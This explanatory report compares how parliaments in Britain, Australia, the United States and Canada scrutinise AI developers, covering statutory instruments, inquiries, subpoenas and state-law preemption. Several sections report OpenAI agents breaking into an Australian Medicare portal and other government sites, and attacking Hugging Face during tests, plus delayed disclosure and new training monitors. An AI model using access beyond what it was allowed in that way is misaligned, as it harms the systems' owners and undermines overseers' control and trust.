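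Most British regulations are statutory instruments, which Parliament can usually only accept or reject as a whole. Under the affirmative procedure, which Hanson promised for the chatbot power, both houses must vote in favour. Under the negative procedure, an instrument becomes or remains law unless either house votes against it within a fixed period, usually 40 days. The government largely controls whether the Commons can hold that vote.

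In the Commons, a small committee with a government majority normally debates an affirmative instrument for up to 90 minutes, and the House then votes without further debate. The Commons last rejected an instrument in 1979, and ministers with a majority of 167 have no reason to expect another defeat.

The House of Lords has more formal power over regulations than over bills, because the Parliament Acts do not cover regulations and MPs cannot override peers who reject them. By convention, peers almost never do. In October 2015 they voted to delay cuts to tax credits until ministers had met certain conditions, and the chancellor abandoned the cuts a month later. After the vote, the government commissioned a review that recommended removing the peers' veto, but the government did not act on the recommendation. Peers more often pass a motion of regret, which has no legal effect.

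A veto is also a poor tool for members who think a rule is too weak. Suppose ministers' regulations on AI incidents leave out near misses. Peers could reject the regulations, but that would leave none at all. If the same rules were in a bill, peers could amend them to include near misses, and the Commons would have to vote on the change.

Ministers can also use regulations to get round a defeat. In 2023 peers refused to let the government lower the threshold at which the police could restrict protests, so the home secretary made the change by regulations a few months later. Peers passed a motion regretting the regulations but declined to block them. In 2024 the High Court ruled them unlawful, because the act did not allow the home secretary to define serious disruption as anything "more than minor". Courts can strike down regulations, but not acts of Parliament. This offers some protection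 if a minister exceeds a power, but very little if the minister never uses it.

Members therefore have most influence over a power while the bill creating it is still before Parliament. They can try to replace "may" with "must", set a deadline like the one peers won in the copyright dispute, or require ministers to consult on a draft and respond to comments. A House of Lords committee examines the powers in each bill and reports on any that go too far. In July it objected to a part of clause 37 of the cyber bill that would let ministers change by regulation how Parliament scrutinises a code of practice. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal from Lord Clement-Jones to remove that power.

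Members had much less time for such work on the AI clause, because ministers tabled it after the committee stages in both houses. They can still use the consultation that follows, since a draft is easier to change before ministers formally put it to Parliament. A select committee can also ask developers in public which incidents they would have to report under the draft.

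## What happens in Australia, where the government lacks a Senate majority?

Australia's Labor government dominates the House of Representatives about as thoroughly as Labour dominates the House of Commons, but it needs ten votes from outside the party to pass anything through the Senate. In the second half of 2026, two parliamentary inquiries into AI ran at the same time, one chaired by a Greens senator and the other by a Labor MP. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei declined to appear before the Greens-chaired inquiry on 1 October. Five days later, OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer to the Labor-chaired one.

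### Ten votes short

Each of the six states elects 12 senators, whatever its population, and two territories elect two each. Senate voting is proportional, so a party normally needs about a seventh of a state's vote to win a seat. House districts elect one member each, as British constituencies do. In May 2025 Labor won 63% of House seats with 34.6% of first-preference votes, a result much like Labour's in Britain a year earlier.

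| | House of Representatives, May 2025 | Senate, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 94 | 29 |
| Coalition (Liberals and Nationals) | 43 | 27 |
| Greens | 1 | 10 |
| One Nation | 0 | 4 |
| Others | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 150 | 76 |

Some members have changed parties since. HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* reports that a Liberal senator, Blyth, joined One Nation on the last sitting day of 2026. The move weakened the Coalition but did not bring Labor closer to a majority.

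A bill needs 39 votes if every senator votes, because a tie defeats it. Labor and the Greens have exactly 39 between them. Labor can also pass bills with the Coalition, which HeadTopics says agreed to support a scheme requiring gas exporters to reserve supplies for Australia. The Greens can therefore hold out for a stricter AI law only if the Coalition refuses to support a weaker one.

The Senate has nearly the same power over legislation as the House. It cannot introduce or amend bills that impose taxes or fund the ordinary running of government, but it can reject them. If it refuses the same bill twice, at least three months apart, the government can seek an election for all the seats in both houses. If the new Senate refuses the bill again, the two houses can vote on it together. Labor would win such a vote on the numbers in the table, with 123 of the 226 members, but it would have to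 risk all its seats first. The houses have voted together only once, in 1974.

### Two inquiries and one invitation

The Senate set up its inquiry on 13 May 2026, on a motion from the Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young, according to Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026), a digital rights group. It referred the inquiry to a references committee, where the government normally has two of the six seats and does not hold the chair. The terms of reference in the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026) cover how well existing rules manage the growth of data centres, including "existing and future deals" between the government and global AI companies. They also cover effects on communities, industries, energy and water, and "any other related matters".

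Hanson-Young chaired the inquiry and had strong views before the hearings. When submissions opened in June, she called AI "the new extractive industry" in the Australian Greens' *Australia’s AI regulation to face some much needed scrutiny* (2026).

The joint select committee needed the approval of both houses, so Labor could have blocked it. In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Coalition frontbenchers Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) claimed it as the Opposition's initiative and welcomed the government's support. Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook* summarises the committee's mandate as the economic, legal, security and social dimensions of AI, including whether existing laws are adequate.

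GetUp, a campaigning organisation, hosted a petition complaining that Labor and the Coalition dominated the joint committee and that Kate Chaney was its only independent member. The public had 16 working days to comment on 14 terms of reference. The petition expressed a suspicion that the two big parties had already decided the findings, but a short timetable is poor evidence of that. David Pocock, an independent senator, also took part and later wrote a dissenting report.

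| | Senate inquiry | Joint committee |
|---|---|---|
| Created | 13 May, by the Senate alone | 20 August, by both houses |
| Chair | Sarah Hanson-Young, Greens | Jo Briskey, Labor, with the Liberal Jonno Duniam as co-chair |
| Party balance | Government in a minority | Labor and the Coalition dominant |
| Asked for Altman and Amodei | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's response | Could not send executives by 1 October | Sent Jason Kwon on 6 October |
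| Report due | 16 November | 30 November |

Hanson-Young's committee asked the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify after the public learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health website. *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify* (Stan, 2026) reported the request on 26 September, five days before the hearing. According to *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI blamed the short notice for its chief executive's absence, and Anthropic reportedly did the same and asked for another date. The complaint was fair for executives who live in California, but OpenAI flew Kwon, its chief strategy officer, to Sydney for 6 October.

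OpenAI decided which committee to appear before first, although each committee chose whom to invite. It told the Senate committee that it would stay in touch about later hearings.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public data. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September, according to the Ukrainian site UA.News, which summarised the *Guardian*'s reporting. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the effect on privacy as minor, and there was no sign that the agent had obtained anyone's personal data.

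For about the first two months of the three-month delay, therefore, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and for roughly another month it knew but did not tell the Australian government.

Altman met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September and did not mention the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that Kwon told the joint committee Altman had not known about it, although others at the company had. If Kwon's account is right, Altman did not mislead Marles, but OpenAI sent its chief executive to the meeting without telling him that one of its agents had broken into Australian government systems.

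According to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, Kwon conceded that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected much sooner. The company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Kwon said it had learned to notify people even with only partial information, and to make sure that several parts of government heard about an incident.

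He also promised more monitoring. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports his evidence that staff could now stop a model's training if it used the internet in ways it was not supposed to. He said the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to alignment (making models behave as people intend) had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". The committee could not verify that figure, and nothing obliges OpenAI to keep the share at that level.

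In his most useful answer, Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not emailed it. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data within federal and state government websites. Information Age counts at least five, while The Straits Times mentions four. Kwon said the company had found no others in Australia, and the committee largely had to take his word for it.

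It also had to rely on Anthropic's own account. Dave Orr, the company's head of safeguards, said by video link that Anthropic had looked for similar breaches of Australian government systems and found none, and that it would notify the authorities within days if it found any.

The hearing also established that both companies decided for themselves whether to report such an incident. Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard as it went along. He thought a law could set one, because "the representatives of society need to make more decisions".

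Both companies said they would welcome compulsory reporting. It would shorten the time between discovery and disclosure, which was about a month in this case, but it would not directly shorten the two months before OpenAI noticed. To do that, a law would have to require developers to keep records of what their agents do and check them promptly.

### What the companies wanted in return

While OpenAI and Anthropic were defending themselves in Canberra and Sydney, each was also waiting for clearance for a large data centre in Australia. A developer planned to build each centre, with the AI company as the main buyer of its computing power. Both companies also wanted changes to copyright law, which they said in their submissions would encourage investment in data centres and allow them to train models in the country.

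In October 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a general exception that would let AI companies mine copyright works without permission. A year later the government was considering an opt-out like the one British ministers had dropped. Its security agencies also wanted models trained locally because they thought it would give Australia "access and influence" over leading AI systems, Information Age reported.

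According to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026), Anthropic's submission asked governments to impose safety obligations on AI developers and called for the industry to slow down. It also asked Australia to adopt frontier models faster for defence and to create targeted copyright exemptions. Google opposed special rules for AI, preferred regulation sector by sector, and warned that Australia could isolate itself from international standards.

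The Australian Broadcasting Corporation, the national broadcaster, disputed the companies' claim that they could not negotiate with so many copyright owners. It said it handled large numbers of contracts on a much smaller budget than theirs. Its head of content, Kate Gilchrist, also opposed an opt-out because it would burden copyright owners.

The government could therefore bargain with the companies. Compulsory incident reporting was a fairly easy concession for OpenAI to make, especially when it was apologising for a late report. Paying for all the Australian work it used would probably cost much more.

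### A draft in the prime minister's office

The joint committee sent Albanese its early advice in a letter on 12 October. It wanted independent experts to work inside leading AI companies and report what they found. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

Pocock revealed that an adviser in the prime minister's office had marked up a copy of the committee's letter before the committee sent it. The news agency AAP saw the markings, which included several suggestions and the word "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Pocock said the committee was serving "a political purpose" rather than providing "genuine parliamentary scrutiny". Briskey and Duniam insisted that it was still working independently, and Briskey said members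 had reached consensus on the letter.

Pocock also said the chair had no time to consider changes, so the adviser may not have changed anything. But the markings make it harder to tell who influenced whom. On 10 November the government announced compulsory safety and security requirements for frontier developers, including independent evaluation, prompt incident reports and a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that the government said these were aligned with the committee's letter. The government had seen a draft of that advice, so the match is weak evidence that the committee persuaded ministers.

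A separate review also helps to explain the announcement. UA.News reported that the government commissioned an urgent review after the Medicare breach and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Two of these were to consider compulsory reporting within fixed deadlines and to consider a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm.

Compulsory reporting was under consideration on 6 October and had become a government commitment five weeks later, but it was still not law at the beginning of December. The joint committee's final report, which made 46 recommendations, called for clear reporting deadlines and a rule that regulators could not use the contents of certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently. This rule should make companies less inclined to wait for all the facts before reporting,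 as OpenAI did, because an early report would be less likely to hurt them.

The final report called for independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, and suggested that companies training abroad could meet the same requirement through AI safety institutes in other countries. It also conditionally supported data centres and local training of frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. The government was already pursuing a similar bargain. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* welcomed the findings but criticised the report for offering no concrete way to share the economic gains. The academy had proposed a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI companies and data centre operators.

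### What the Senate can demand from ministers

The Senate can order a minister to hand over documents by a fixed date, and Labor cannot defeat a motion for such an order on its own. An order could cover OpenAI's email to Services Australia, Marles's briefing for his meeting with Altman, or ministers' correspondence about data centres.

Ministers can respond by claiming public interest immunity, which means arguing that publication would do the public more harm than good. Common grounds include cabinet secrecy, national security and commercial confidentiality. The Senate expects ministers to specify the harm, and maintains that it decides whether to accept the claim. Governments disagree, and no court has settled the matter in the Senate's case. The Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research body, calculated in 2025 that the government had complied with about a third of such orders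 in the previous parliament.

When a minister refuses to release documents, the Senate can apply political pressure. In October 2025 the Coalition, the Greens and independents lengthened question time over Lynelle Briggs's unpublished review of public appointments. The government released the review in December. Papers about an unfinished data centre deal would be harder to obtain, because ministers could more plausibly claim that publication would damage negotiations.

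Senators can also question ministers and officials at estimates hearings, which are held in public several times a year. The hearings examine departments' spending, which in practice covers most of what departments do. Government senators chair them, but any senator can ask questions, and officials who do not know an answer must normally provide it later in writing. A senator could ask Services Australia who opened OpenAI's email, when they told a minister, and why the agency had not noticed the breach on its own, most of which Kwon could not have answered.

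Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house can itself punish a person or company for contempt. A person can be jailed for up to six months or fined up to A$5,000, and a company can be fined up to A$25,000. To count as contempt, conduct must improperly interfere with the work of the house, its committees or its members, or be intended or likely to do so. If a house jails someone, its warrant must set out the details, so that a court can check whether the conduct could count as contempt. This power is clearer than that of the House of Commons, and the government could not protect a company in the Senate without other parties' votes.

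The maximum fine would hardly affect OpenAI. It would cover less than an hour of the company's review of its agents' past behaviour, which was costing more than US$500,000 a day. The Senate, like the Commons, also cannot enforce its orders against someone who stays in California.

Senators have also been reluctant to use the penalties. In April 2024 Nick McKim, a Greens senator who chaired an inquiry into supermarket prices, warned Brad Banducci, the head of Woolworths, that he could go to prison for not answering a question about the company's return on equity. The Senate never punished him. The act's protection for witnesses may be more useful for AI oversight, because it makes it a crime to penalise someone for giving evidence to a committee. An employee could testify about a skipped safety test with some legal protection against dismissal, at least in Australia.

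### Did an independent Senate learn more?

On the Medicare breach, the government-chaired committee got the better evidence. Kwon was senior enough to admit fault and explain who had known what, and Briskey did not protect him, calling the incident "utterly unacceptable". Hanson-Young's committee was free to demand that Altman appear, but he did not come to Canberra on 1 October. Her public demand may have made it harder for OpenAI to send nobody to Sydney, but this is a guess, because OpenAI had already lodged a submission with the joint committee and might have sent someone anyway.

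An earlier Senate inquiry, the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, had similar trouble. In November 2024 it complained about developers' "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. It wanted a new law to classify general-purpose AI models as high-risk. The Australian Government (2026) did not table its response until 1 April 2026, the day it signed its memorandum with Anthropic.

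The Senate's advantage was that its inquiry could examine the government's deals with AI companies without a government MP deciding how far it went. The inquiry could also begin three months before both houses agreed on a joint committee. The joint committee wanted a standing parliamentary committee on AI, as an earlier committee had in the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*. The government can block a joint committee in the House, but the Senate could create its own committee.

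The Senate has more influence over copyright through its votes than through its inquiries. An opt-out would almost certainly require a change to the Copyright Act, which would need the votes of 39 senators. Pocock's dissenting report opposed opt-outs and any change to copyright law for three years. Duniam said that Australian copyright holders must control how companies use their work and be paid for it. One defeat in the Senate could be enough to stop an opt-out, whereas British peers defeated their government five times over AI and copyright and still did not get a disclosure duty.

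## What happens in the United States when one party holds the presidency and both chambers?

Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress from January 2025, and President Trump wanted as little regulation of AI as possible. But on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from his main budget bill. The majority was much less willing to make its own rules, and by December 2026 it had passed no safety law for frontier developers. A subcommittee on disaster management ran the majority's best-known inquiry into OpenAI.

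### What members of Congress owe the president

Congress is a useful test case because its members depend on the executive much less than British MPs do. The Constitution bars them from holding executive office while they serve in Congress, so the president cannot keep a hundred of them loyal by giving them ministerial posts. A lost vote cannot bring down the administration or cause an early election.

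The president can still punish dissent by backing a rival in a primary, the election in which voters choose a party's candidate. In 2026 Trump backed Ken Paxton over John Cornyn, the sitting Republican senator from Texas. Paxton became the candidate and lost the seat to a Democrat, according to Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026). Punishing dissent this way can therefore hurt the president too.

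The majority party controls the committees. It supplies every chair, the chairs choose the hearing topics, and the majority can outvote the minority on whether to issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents. Every Senate committee has had subpoena power since 1946 and every House committee since 1974 (Kriner and Schickler 2014, *Investigating the President*). Many House chairs can issue a subpoena alone, while Senate committees generally require a vote or the agreement of the most senior minority member.

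A congressional subpoena is much stronger than a summons from the House of Commons. Most of the leading Western developers are American, so their executives cannot avoid it by staying at home. Defying one is a crime punishable by up to a year in jail, although the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can also enforce a subpoena without the Justice Department by suing. In 2016 it voted 96 to 0 to sue the head of Backpage, a classified advertising website, who had ignored a subpoena in an inquiry into sex trafficking. A federal judge ordered him to hand over the documents.

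Members of the minority party cannot issue subpoenas on their own. They can write to companies, publish reports and hold unofficial hearings that nobody has to attend. Any senator can also place a hold on a bill or nominee, which warns that they will object to considering it quickly. Party leaders can overcome a hold, but doing so takes up time on the Senate floor. A hold can put pressure on the administration but has no direct effect on a developer.

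The minority's strongest tool is the filibuster. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so the 53 Republicans needed seven Democrats even when they all agreed. Certain budget bills are exempt and can pass with a simple majority, which gives legislators a reason to attach unpopular policies to them.

### Does a party investigate its own president?

The political scientist David Mayhew found that between 1946 and 2002 Congress investigated the executive about as often when one party held the presidency and both chambers as when control was divided. He counted only investigations that produced at least 20 days of front-page stories in the *New York Times*, and he counted a short investigation the same as one that lasted years.

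In "Divided Government and Congressional Investigations" (2008), Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz updated Mayhew's work using measures of how long and intense each investigation was. They found that Congress investigated much more under divided government, especially when the opposition party was united (summarised in Kriner, 2009, *Can Enhanced Oversight Repair "The Broken Branch"?*). When a united majority shared the president's party, it investigated much less.

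Kriner's study of the Iraq war measures the effect. From the invasion in March 2003 to the end of 2006, while Republicans controlled Congress, committees held about fifty days of hearings critical of the administration's handling of the war. Democrats, then in the minority, held almost a tenth of these unofficially. After Democrats won both chambers, they held more critical hearings in fifteen months than Republicans had in almost four years, and the monthly average rose fourfold.

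Some of that increase had other causes, since Congress also sat for more days and the war got worse. In Kriner's statistical models, the increase is a little under threefold after adjusting for days in session, and about twofold after also adjusting for casualties and major events. Even the lower estimate is based on one war and one change of control, and the Democrats won largely because of that war.

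Kriner and Eric Schickler studied a much longer period, 1898 to 2014, for their book *Investigating the President* (2016). They reported in Good Authority that they had counted nearly 12,000 days of investigative hearings and found that divided government had the largest effect when the parties were far apart. From the late 1930s to the 1970s, when both parties were deeply divided internally, some committee chairs investigated presidents of their own party. J. William Fulbright, a Democrat, held critical hearings on Lyndon Johnson's war in Vietnam.

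The evidence is stronger for the House than for the Senate. Brookings' *Divided government, disruptive president* describes Kriner and Schickler's result as a finding about House committees. David Parker and Matthew Dull's study of 1947 to 2004, cited in LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014), found that divided government increased investigations in the House but not in the Senate.

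MacDonald and McGrath (2016) found an exception in hearings from 1946 to 2010. When one party gains full control after a period of divided government, committees hold as many oversight hearings in the first session as they do under divided government, and use these hearings to revisit what the previous president's officials did. Similarly, in March 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their AI products.

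All of this research measures investigations of the executive. In their 2014 article, Kriner and Schickler counted a hearing only if it alleged misconduct by some part of the executive branch, so a hearing on OpenAI's conduct would not normally count. They also found that these hearings, unlike more routine oversight, lower the president's approval rating, which gives the president's party a strong reason to avoid them.

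A Republican senator can attack OpenAI without damaging the party in the way that attacking a Republican administration would. The research should therefore apply fairly well to questions about what the administration does for AI developers, but much less well to questions about what the developers do themselves.

### The ban that 99 senators removed

The House passed the budget bill by one vote, 215 to 214, on 22 May 2025. The bill included a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the ban and would have voted against the bill if she had.

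In the Senate, Ted Cruz led the effort to keep the ban. Its supporters offered to shorten it to five years and apply it only to states seeking federal broadband grants, according to *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed to a compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it.

If all 47 Democrats voted to remove the ban, they needed only four of the 53 Republicans. Once they clearly had those four, the other Republicans had little reason to defend a ban that would lose, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The 99 votes therefore exaggerate how many senators opposed the policy, though they do show that Republicans risked little by voting against it.

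Republicans had several reasons to break with their party. Many believe in leaving power to the states, and Republican governors campaigned against the ban. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, was still making this case in December 2026, when he objected to a proposed three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But Fiefia thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so his argument does not rule out a federal law on frontier models.

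Child safety was another reason, and it is hard for a politician to oppose. States had passed laws on child safety and on copying people's voices and likenesses, and Congress had offered nothing comparable to replace them. Blackburn represents Nashville's musicians, whom Tennessee had protected from AI imitations of their voices in 2024. She objected mainly to giving up state laws and getting nothing in return. In March 2026 she proposed a bill that would override state laws while protecting children, creators and conservative speech, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026).

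Some Republicans also distrust large technology companies, which they accuse of censoring conservatives and harming children. They saw a ban on state laws as a favour to these companies. The pressure on Republican leaders came partly from what King called the intra-party mode, and it worked because members had voters, governors and local industries behind them.

### Trying again without the votes

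The administration and its allies kept trying to override state laws.

| Date | Attempt | Result by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Add a ban to the annual defence bill | Failed |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order to sue states and withhold some broadband money | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework asking Congress for a national standard | No law |
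| 2026 | Add an override to bills on children's online safety | No law |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that federal rules displace some state laws | Not a law |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act introduced in the House | Under revision |

The defence bill was a poor way to get round the Democrats because it needed 60 votes in the Senate. Lima-Strong reported that Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, called the ban "a poison pill" and promised to block it. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* describes the later plan to use children's safety bills as a third attempt. That plan was aimed at one of the Republicans' objections to the first attempt.

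An executive order needs no votes, but it is much weaker than a statute. By May 2026 the Justice Department had set up a group to challenge state laws in court, but the Commerce Department had not finished its list of the laws it considered too onerous, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

Threats of litigation may still have had some effect. In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with one based on giving people notice, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). However, Colorado's politicians had been trying to revise the law since 2024, so the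 lawsuits cannot fully explain the change.

Supporters of overriding state AI laws gradually had to offer more in return. The 2025 ban would have stopped states from enforcing their laws and created no federal safety rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would freeze state laws about how companies develop AI for three years and impose duties on the largest developers. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and let independent auditors check their compliance every six months. They could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

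The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would cover only developers training models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would stop states from imposing their own requirements for audits, incident reports and openness about risks. On 19 November, after the Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month.

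The 99 to 1 vote therefore protected existing state laws and left states free to pass new ones, even though Congress would not regulate AI itself. California adopted SB 53, its law on frontier developers, less than three months later.

### Hawley writes to OpenAI

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had wanted to regulate AI developers well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September 2025 he and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced models before release, but their bill did not become law. Committees never voted on most AI bills, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Committee chairs, who belong to the majority party, largely decide which bills get a vote.

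Hawley could also act through his subcommittee on disaster management. On 9 September 2026 he sent Sam Altman a letter with 16 questions and asked for answers and documents by 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He asked why OpenAI had continued its tests after seeing signs of rogue behaviour. He also asked the company to identify every incident since its founding in which its agents had broken into test environments or outside systems, and to provide its policies on handling such incidents.

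In the letter, Hawley asked about real gaps in METR's investigation. METR's researchers had spent six days at OpenAI and mainly examined one week of the agents' activity. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that they did not establish when OpenAI found out what the agents were doing. But Hawley had already concluded that OpenAI "knew" and let the tests continue. He also complained that the investigators could not question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity.

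By early December there was no public sign of a full reply from OpenAI or a subpoena. Hawley would probably have needed other senators' support to issue a subpoena. He might have got it from Democrats, since senators from both parties had sent OpenAI questions (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

Greg Casar, a House Democrat with no power to compel OpenAI, asked the company for its internal incident logs by 24 August. It sent some of them a week late. Casar complained to Altman that a supervised visit by "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for publishing the evidence. Still, for a legislator who cannot compel disclosure, a partial set of logs is better than a promise of cooperation.

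Mother Jones dismissed Hawley's inquiry as "a mild concession" to growing opposition to the industry. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the criticism is reasonable as long as the inquiry consists only of a letter. Hawley had much stronger tools than any British committee chair, but there is little evidence that he used them.

His inquiry fits the distinction between attacking a company and attacking the president. None of the questions reported in the press was about what the administration had known about OpenAI's tests or why it had no power to stop them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that fits less well. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers.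 The release embarrassed the administration on an issue that divides Republicans, but it came on 19 November, after his party had lost the election.

### The president's alternative

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements on the day that Hawley wrote to it. By 14 September, Axios had reported that Trump had rejected guardrails for AI and said that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

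On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

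An outside auditor could find problems that a company's own staff had missed or preferred not to mention. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan also relied on auditors, but it would have given them full access to records and staff, backed by large fines. Because the accord needed no vote in Congress, senators could not amend it to add that access and those fines, or filibuster it.

The administration had earlier considered stricter rules. In May, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyberattacks, officials discussed requiring government clearance before companies released certain frontier models, according to National Law Review. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the approval of medicines. This requirement would have been stricter than almost anything in the bills before Congress. However, if a president can introduce such a system by executive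 order, the president can also drop it without Congress's approval.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Democrats will take over every committee chair in January, so Hawley will lose his, and his inquiry will probably end unless a Democrat continues it.

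Democrats expect to use their new powers often. Robert Garcia, who is likely to chair the House Oversight Committee, responded to the result with "LAWYER UP", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, the administration's decisions on chip exports, and links between the White House and the industry, among other things. The research on divided government suggests that chip exports and the White House's industry links will get far more attention than they did under Republicans. It is less informative about safety disclosures, which Republicans had already started asking about.

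It is not clear who will lead this work. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a select committee on AI. In November, some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against the idea because they wanted to keep the subject for themselves. Oversight of AI could therefore be divided among several committees, as it is in Britain, though each could issue subpoenas. A new cross-party caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to help write AI bills and look into incidents, but a caucus cannot compel anyone to testify.

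Passing a law will be much harder than investigating. The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats vote together.

| What Democrats want to do | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| End debate on it in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

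Supporters of a modest bill on incident reporting should be able to find four Republican senators to back it, given how many have criticised AI companies. Finding 11, plus about 31 Republicans in the House, would mean persuading many of them to defy Trump openly. Trump told an interviewer before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto", although he also expected to make some deals.

Democrats could try to attach AI rules to a bill that Trump needs, as Republicans did with the ban on state laws. The annual defence bill is an obvious candidate. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020 over unrelated disputes, including one about legal protections for technology companies, and both chambers overrode him within ten days.

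## How far does the executive dominate in Canada and Japan?

The governments of Canada and Japan both control their lower houses, and their upper houses are unlikely to block them. The Canadian Senate can veto almost any bill, but its members are unelected and nearly always give way. Japan's upper house is elected and has obstructed several governments, but since February 2026 the ruling party has had enough seats in the lower house to overrule it.

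### Three rebels in Ottawa

Canada's Liberals had 174 of the 343 seats in the House of Commons after by-elections on 13 April 2026, two more than they needed for a majority. Voters had given them 169 a year earlier. Narcity's *Carney promises collaboration, substantive debate in majority Parliament* (2026) attributes the difference to four Conservatives and a New Democrat who had joined them since November. Van Dyk and Aiello's *‘A great time to be a Liberal’* (2026) reports that the Liberals also took a Quebec seat from the Conservatives on 31 August. That would give them 175 seats if nobody else had joined or left the party.

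The Speaker, a Liberal, votes only to break ties, so April's figures gave the government 173 votes to 169. Three Liberals could have defeated it by voting with a united opposition. After August's gain it would take four. In Britain it would take 84 government MPs. But Canadian MPs rarely rebel, partly because nobody can stand for election under a party's name without its leader's approval.

A majority also changes who controls the committees. Until April the pro-independence Bloc Québécois held the deciding votes on them, so the opposition parties could start an inquiry that ministers did not want. In June 2024, under an earlier minority government, those parties voted in the full House to order the release of papers about a federal green technology fund. Ministers supplied redacted versions, and the dispute took up nearly all of the House's time that autumn.

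The Liberals can now limit debate on bills. They can also take control of committees by changing the standing orders, which needs only a majority vote. The opposition still has some protection, because the rules have the official opposition chair a few committees. One is the ethics committee, whose Conservative chair, John Brassard, kept his post under the majority government.

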